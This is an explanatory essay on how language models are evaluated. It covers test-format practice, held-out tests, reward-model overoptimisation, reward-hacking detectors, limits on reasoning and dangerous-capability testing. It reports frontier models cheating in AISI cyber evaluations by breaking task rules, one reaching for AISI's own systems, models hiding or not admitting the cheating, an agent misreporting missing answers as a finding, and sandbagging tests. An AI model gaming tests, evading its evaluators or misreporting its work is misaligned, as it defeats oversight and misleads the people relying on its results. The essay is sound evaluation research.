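A model's training can also include the kind of question used in a test, but none of the test's own questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) show that this distorts comparisons between models, although they don't regard it as cheating.

Researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained all the models further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before retesting on GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and no significant gap remained.

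Changing the question format helped to separate the effects of practice from those of contamination. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options, and the newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers listed the same options under letters, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers put MMLU in the cloze format, that lead disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models' lead on MMLU came largely from being better at choosing letters.

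The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches a model mathematics as well as a format. A newer model that had already trained on such material may really be better at word problems, which would benefit its users. But the experiment undermines the idea that its developers had found a generally more efficient way to pretrain. The extra practice also changed the GSM8K rankings, moving the average model 7.7 places and one model 21.

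The study is also relevant to the debate over emergent abilities. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After these models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Part of what had looked like a sudden gain in knowledge therefore came from models learning late how to handle the test's format.

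Developers have since treated this as a practical problem. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer sets and chat examples out of the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, partly because such data tends to affect test scores disproportionately and can obscure the effects of other data sources. They added this data in the later stages.

Researchers have also found models trained on test problems with only the numbers changed, something between practice and contamination. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such a model can improve on the benchmark even when reinforcement learning rewards its answers at random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so a gain suggests the model had already learned something very close to the test.

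### Choosing methods by the same test

A team can overfit to a test that its model was never trained on. If 20 training recipes are equally good and each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.7 points above the true level. The team will pick that recipe and report its score, but the advantage will disappear on a fresh test.

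Experience with image recognition suggests that this distorts rankings less than one might fear. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. All the models scored lower on the new sets, but those that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, even though the newest models had had the most time to adapt to the old ones. This is less clear for language models, whose developers choose their own training data, often with particular tests in mind.

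The standard check is a held-out test, which developers don't use for any decision. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, set four tests aside while they built OLMo 2 and ran them only after settling on the final models. The new 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 8.0 points higher than the previous one on the six development tests in their main results. On the held-out tests, it gained 6.5 points on AGIEval (exam questions), 8.9 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 19.2 on TriviaQA (quiz questions) and 39.8 on GSM8K.

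The GSM8K gain is somewhat suspect because the model had practised similar questions, though the ones it was scored on were new to it. When the team noticed that the model was poor at mathematics, it used 200 of the 1,319 test questions to develop better training data and reported results only on the rest. The training data also included GSM8K's official practice problems. A held-out test can later become a development test, as GSM8K had by the time of Olmo 3.

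Ettinger and colleagues held out four tests for Olmo 3. The table compares OLMo 2 with Olmo 3 on the two abilities that improved most on the development tests.

| Model size | Ability | Development tests, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | Held-out test, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | Programming | 20.5, 39.7 (+19.2) | LBPP: 8.2, 21.8 (+13.6) |
| 32 billion | Mathematics | 53.9, 61.9 (+8.0) | DeepMind Math: 22.0, 29.6 (+7.6) |
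| 7 billion | Programming | 10.4, 30.7 (+20.3) | LBPP: 3.1, 17.1 (+14.0) |
| 7 billion | Mathematics | 41.7, 54.7 (+13.0) | DeepMind Math: 16.2, 23.7 (+7.5) |

In programming, the gain on held-out tests was about 70% of the gain on the tests that guided development, for both model sizes. In mathematics, it was 95% for the larger model and 58% for the smaller one. These percentages are rough because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, but the gains clearly extended beyond the tests that guided development. The larger model also gained 13.0 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

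The fourth test, MMLU-Pro, is less informative because it uses lettered options, as MMLU does. The larger model gained 2.8 points on it, but practice with that format would raise scores on both tests. A held-out test protects better against this if its format also differs from that of the development tests. Comparisons with other companies' models are even less reliable, since those companies may have used the same tests during development. Walsh and colleagues therefore want developers to state which tests they monitored.

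### Optimising against an imperfect reward

For many requests, such as writing a letter, no program can check whether an answer is good. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, this training also favours answers that the reward model overrates.

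Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward of its answers.

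One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. The gold reward then follows

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, while α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. If α = 1, β = 0.25 and the original model's average reward is set to zero, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a gold reward of 0.83, and the best of 148 gives the peak of 1.00. The best of 1,000 gives 0.95 and the best of 60,000 only 0.66, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises to a peak and then falls.

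The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than guessing. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early.

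Developers can detect the problem by scoring checkpoints with a measure that training doesn't use, and stop training when that measure peaks. The gold reward was a model's output, however, so the experiment shows the shape of the curve but not where human judgements would peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

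### Detecting reward hacking

Rewards from a program that checks answers are harder to inflate, but a model may still pass the check without doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking and can happen in training or in a test. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combines 11 public datasets, with 92,761 entries, to measure how well language models recognise reward hacking. The examples range from padding an answer to raise its score to tampering with the grading program.

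Six models classified 5,021 transcripts as hacking or clean. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962 and was right about 93% of the time. But on two datasets in which models used tools over many steps, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the others. Qwen 3.5 Flash's accuracy, for instance, fell from 96.1% to 80.2%. The two datasets also differ from the rest in length and type of task, so tool use may not be the only cause. Still, evaluators increasingly have to monitor transcripts of this kind.

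Training a detector helped mainly on the format it was trained on. After training on free-form transcripts, a small model reached an AUROC of 0.997 on other free-form transcripts but only 0.445 on multiple-choice examples, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on multiple-choice examples reached 0.999 on that format but only 0.492 on free-form transcripts.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when cheating is rare. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean transcripts. If 100 of 10,000 test runs involved cheating, the same error rate would produce about 218 false alarms, more than twice the number of real cases. Someone therefore has to read the flagged transcripts before a team changes any scores.

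### Cheating in capability evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, combines automated monitoring with manual review. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task has rules about what the model may do. AISI counts a shortcut to the goal as cheating if the model breaks these rules or goes outside the task's scope. The label doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive.

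A language model read the full record of each run and marked attempts to cheat. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and used cases people had identified to estimate how many attempts it missed. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

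These are minimum rates, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11.3% to 17.5%, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter a lot. In one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

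Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was only somewhat more reliable. The Decoder reports that the reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cases.

An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it succeeds and the evaluator counts the result. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them, but this review delays the results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its own records that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security tasks, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Rates this low would hardly change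 an average score. CAISI finds these cases by having several AI reviewers rate each transcript and averaging their confidence.

When cheating is common, the score depends heavily on how the evaluator counts it. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 12 by cheating and fails 28. It scores 72% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 68% (60 of 88) if the 12 tasks are left out. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of them honestly. Leaving them out can also distort the score if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks.

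METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test includes more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

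| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval is very wide. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its best competitors in software and research tasks.

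## Finding what a model cannot do

Even an accurate average score gives little idea of which tasks a model fails or why, because it combines failures that may be unrelated. Researchers looking for limitations therefore start from a hypothesis about a failure, write tasks that vary one feature at a time, and try to rule out other explanations for the errors.

The research group Epoch AI built a test of whether a model gets better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly. The test compares a model's later attempts with its earlier ones, so it can reveal a failure to improve even in a model that plays fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models struggled to learn from experience in this way.

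Simple questions can also expose a weakness that a high average hides. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and someone asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Koh's *Current LLM Evaluations Do Not Sufficiently Measure All We Need* describes a 2024 experiment that posed this problem with varying numbers. The largest models of the time scored 85% or more on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, but the best of them, GPT-4o, solved only 65% of the Alice problems. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a weakness that affected a few dozen of them would barely change a model's average score.

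A model can score low on the Alice problem for different reasons. It might leave Alice out of the count, or it might handle family relationships poorly in general. A researcher could ask the same model how many girls the family has. If it answers correctly but still gets the number of the brother's sisters wrong, the second explanation becomes unlikely.

Another experiment that Koh describes shows why such controls matter. Researchers split multiple-choice questions into separate statements, one true and three false, and asked models to judge each. The models' verdicts on the true statements agreed with their multiple-choice answers up to 91% of the time, but their verdicts on the false statements agreed only 51% of the time, because they often called those statements true. The models may not have known that the other options were wrong, or they may have tended to answer "true" to anything.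 Asking whether each statement is false would help to separate these explanations, because a habit of agreeing would then lead the models to call statements false.

### Matched pairs of questions

The most useful design for finding what a model cannot do is the matched pair, two versions of a problem that differ in one respect. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 word problems, but only 70 after a researcher changes the names and numbers and keeps the reasoning the same. If the researcher treats the two versions as separate tests, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.10).

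Comparing the problems one by one gives a clearer answer. Suppose 12 problems went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right. The other 86 came out the same both times, so they carry no information about the direction of the change. If the new names and numbers made no difference, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The sign test asks how often 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2:

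p = 2 × [C(14, 12) + C(14, 13) + C(14, 14)] / 2¹⁴ = 2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The factor of 2 accounts for an equally uneven split in the opposite direction. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 77 experiments, so the change probably made the model worse.

The test can still mislead a researcher who chose the problems badly. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of solving any of the 100 problems, and the researcher keeps only those it solved the first time. On a second attempt it will miss about 16 of these 80 by chance, and no newly solved problems can offset those misses because the researcher threw out all the failures. Testing many changes also makes false positives more likely. Someone who tests ten harmless changes at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false weakness.

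A significant result also does not establish the cause. The new numbers may be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder, or the original problems may have been in the training data (contamination). To narrow down the cause, an evaluator could change only the names in one set of pairs and only the numbers in another, keeping the new numbers similar in size to the originals.

### The reversal curse

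In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues asked whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They invented facts about fictional people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They trained GPT-3 on some facts with the name first and on others with the description first, using 30 wordings of each fact, and tested it in both directions.

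| Order in training | Correct when the question kept the order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers also checked the models' probabilities for signs of partial knowledge. They prompted a model with a person's description after training it on text that gave the name first. The model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, which ruled out a failure of comprehension and showed that the problem lay in what they had retained from training.

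A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the second figure covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, and because the web contains many more pages about celebrities than about their parents. The argument therefore rests mainly on the first experiment, whose invented facts avoid both problems.

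Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on reversed text as well as ordinary text greatly improves performance on reversed questions. Current models can also work around the problem by searching the web, or by listing likely candidates and checking each one in the direction used in training. These workarounds are good enough for most users, but they don't show that models now learn facts in both directions. Testing that would require repeating the original experiment with search and written reasoning switched off.

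### Changing names, numbers and length

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied the paired design to the GSM8K word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers, producing 50 versions of each. They also varied the difficulty by adding one or two conditions to each problem. In another set, they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones.

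The table shows three of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Varying the difficulty reveals differences between models that look fairly similar on the original problems. Adding two more conditions cut Gemma's score almost in half but did not affect o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering.

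Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The tests with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. In a reanalysis, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found that most of the individual drops in performance were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers. A model that is poor at arithmetic would do worse on larger numbers even if it had memorised nothing.

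The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are harder to explain away. Most models hardly improved even when the researchers first showed them eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark. This weakens the objection that school problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader might reasonably assume that the examiner wants the small kiwis left out. However, the stronger models solved most of the problems with irrelevant remarks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they could not reason at all.

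Changing names and numbers in primary-school problems no longer reveals much about leading models, as the GPT-4o row already suggested in 2024. Researchers now apply the method to other material. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 elementary text and image prompts, covering 20 basic abilities, to test whether models can solve easy tasks and slight variations of them every time. In one prompt, models must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Google reports that leading models made significant progress on the set over six months, and it has invited the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong. This will keep the test hard, but questions chosen because a model failed them can't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general.

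### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles of graded difficulty to test models that write out long reasoning. Each puzzle could be made larger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom.

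Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Both kinds failed almost completely on large puzzles. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. The researchers called the failure on large puzzles a collapse in accuracy and took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

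Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, naming the model Claude Opus as co-author. The reply's first main objection was that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than the models were allowed to produce, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short for that reason. The second was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves, models wrote a correct one for 15 disks.

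Lawsen later said that the reply began as a joke and contained mistakes. The point about River Crossing is correct, but the output limit explains less than the reply suggested. Solving a tower of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The table is for a hypothetical model that writes each move in ten tokens and gets it right 99.5% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
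| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so the limit matters only from about 13 disks, but they were already failing at around ten. The last column suggests a different explanation. A single mistake fails the whole puzzle, so a model that is equally reliable on every move would still appear to collapse between five and ten disks. Real models' errors may not be this regular, but a steep fall in the score does not by itself show that reasoning breaks down at some size.

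*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, tested both objections. The researchers had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to remove the pressure on output length, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models handled more than 100 pairs. The claim about River Crossing was therefore mostly wrong, but the models still had difficulty carrying out a long procedure without error.

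That weakness is a real limit for a single model writing one long answer, but a system built around a similar model can avoid it. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used such a system to complete a tower of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time in a fresh prompt, and took repeated votes on each move.

### Failures at real work

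Puzzles make it easy to vary one feature of a task, but few people need a model to solve them. Epoch AI instead tests models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job*, published in February 2026, argued for choosing tasks that people do regularly and periodically testing AI on them. The best agents failed every task in that first attempt.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models that attempted tasks from Epoch's work. Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

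*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how these percentages were scored in the previous round, when the leading models also averaged 65%. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the items on a list of requirements, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Despite the 65% average, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The missing items may be the difficult ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

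The descriptions of the failures are more useful than the scores. In research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for a model that must improve its own drafts. In the earlier round, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a staff designer made a simple one.

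Another failure from that round closely resembles the argument over the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

An automatic scorer would probably have missed most of this, which is the main reason to read failures by hand. The reader sorts the wrong answers by type and counts each type. Ideally, a second person sorts the same answers independently. If a particular mistake accounts for 5% of all failures, a random sample of only 60 failures has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

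Reading doesn't establish causes, though, and Epoch's evidence comes from one organisation's tasks and its own standards for good work. Matched pairs of runs could test the hypothesis that models "rely on their first attempts". One run in each pair would follow the usual instructions, and the other would have to produce three different drafts before choosing one. If the runs with three drafts did no better, the weakness would more likely lie in the models' judgement than in their failure to try again.

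### A limit of the model or of the test

Researchers can often catch a faulty test before blaming the model. They can run a known correct solution through the scorer, which would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles because no such solution exists. They can also ask capable people to do the tasks under the same conditions, and check whether the failed answers stop partway or whether the model did something sensible that the scorer wasn't designed to handle.

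Unclear instructions are a common cause of failure. Epoch AI (2025) found that success on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, often depends on how the model interprets ambiguous instructions. A model that chooses a reasonable interpretation other than the intended one fails the task even if it can use the computer well. This may still matter to an employer, who also gives ambiguous instructions, but it is not the difficulty with computers that the benchmark's name suggests.

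Testers can also check a failure by changing the conditions. If more time, a different prompt or access to tools removes the failure, the set-up was at least partly responsible for it. This kind of elicitation can go on indefinitely, so a negative result always depends on how hard the testers tried.

### How long a limitation lasts

Findings about limitations go out of date quickly, and not always because the model has improved. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, so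 some of the earlier limitation may have come from the older scaffolding.

Epoch's tests show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose about 17 points from one version to the next, while the score of OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%.

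As simple mistakes disappear, the remaining weaknesses become harder to turn into test questions. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay based on early use of the model, argues that the model's gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A researcher can instantly check an answer about how many sisters Alice has, but judging whether a model has noticed the most important result in a dataset takes an expert who has studied the data.

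Publishing a failure can also lead developers to train on the published examples or similar ones, so that later models pass them but still have the underlying weakness. Researchers can guard against this by keeping some templates private and generating new problems for each model. They should also record the model version, the settings and the date, because a specific finding such as "GPT-4 could not do this in 2023 without written reasoning" stays true even after newer models make the general claim "language models cannot do this" false.

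## Testing for dangerous capabilities

AI safety researchers use the term "dangerous capabilities" for abilities that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. An ability counts as dangerous even if the model doesn't tend to use it. Safety teams and governments test for these capabilities mainly to decide what protections a model needs before people can use it.

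*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and use the results to guide their decisions. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the first Gemini models for persuasion and deception, hacking, the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help, and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported some early warning signs.

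Companies were meanwhile writing tests for dangerous capabilities into safety frameworks, which state which abilities would trigger which protections. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. The EU's AI Act then made part of this practice law. Since August 2025, it has required companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't list particular tests or pass marks, so much depends on how evaluators design the tests.

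### From a possible harm to a decision

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends starting from a specific pathway to harm and working out where an AI system would make a difference. For example, a company might worry that criminals with little technical training could use its model to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. These criminals have a motive and a way to collect the money, but they lack the skill to take over a network, so the company needs to know whether its model can supply that skill.

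Evaluators can't test a model's hacking ability on real targets such as hospitals, so they use tasks that stand in for real attacks. The simplest are questions about computer security. Capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters, are more realistic, and a program can score them. A cyber range simulates a whole network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles, but moved to building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

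Any stand-in task can miss part of the danger. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind doesn't rule out useful help with another. AISI also wants experts in the field to check that success on a stand-in task indicates the ability it is meant to test.

The company then tries to elicit the best performance the model is capable of and compares it with a baseline that suits the pathway. The baseline should be experts if the model would replace a skilled accomplice, and beginners using an internet search if it would assist beginners. The baseline can change considerably depending on factors such as how much time people get and whether they are paid to do well.

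AISI also compares models with people by grading its tasks according to the experience a person would need. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that, in AISI's results from December 2025, models succeeded on apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier, and that in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

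Before running the tests, the company should decide what result would count as dangerous. If it waits until the scores are in and the release date is close, it will be tempted to explain away a worrying result. For example, it might decide that a model crosses the threshold if it takes over the test network at least once in 20 runs, each with a budget of $500. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would cross that threshold 88% of the time, but a model with a 2% chance would cross it only 33% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the weaker model succeed at least once, the company would need 149 runs, at a cost of about $74,500. Criminals using the weaker model would pay $25,000 on average for one success, which is not much compared with a large ransom.

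If the model crosses the threshold, the company can add safeguards, limit who may use the model, delay the release, or test further. AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, and worrying results lead to one or two weeks of work that includes manual elicitation. The most serious cases lead to several weeks of work by experts, sometimes including trials of whether people perform harmful tasks better with the model.

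### Why elicitation matters

One genuine success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A model that fails might still succeed if the testers tried harder, so a low score is evidence of safety only if they tried about as hard as the people they are worried about would.

Testers can try to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities by giving it tools and scaffolding, allowing it more attempts, or letting it use more computation on each attempt. They can also train it further on tasks similar to those in the test, improve the prompts and settings, and switch off or get around its safeguards.

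The token budget can make a large difference to test results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI saw the same pattern when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Scaffolding also affects results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the scaffolding condensed the record of a long run, which kept the relevant information available to the model.

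OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI recommends reporting the result as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers refine their prompts and tools on the same tasks they later use for scoring. AISI therefore uses separate tasks for refinement and scoring. Models may also succeed at some tasks by cheating. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes that came from reward hacking.

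A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. This is reassuring, although its reasoning often showed awareness that it was being tested.

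The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on its purpose. A test of what a teenager could casually do with a model needs much less than a test of what a government's hackers could do. AISI tries to match its effort to the risk, but wrote that it was still far from being able to claim it had found the upper limit of a model's abilities.

### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the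 UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

The earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers wanted to learn whether a model could find a way through such a network by itself. They gave each model no guidance beyond its goal, which was in effect to gain administrator control of the research part of the network.

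AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on December 1. The run counts, times and costs in the table come from press coverage of the full report.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a Wilson interval of about 76% to 100% for the true success rate, so there is little doubt that the model can reliably do this task.

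Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

These results also show why the token budget matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At the same average price per token, even the $50 run would have used about 22 million. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would probably have recorded no successes and might have concluded that the model could not succeed on the range.

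### What the conditions of the test allow one to conclude

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which is necessary when testing ability, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions.

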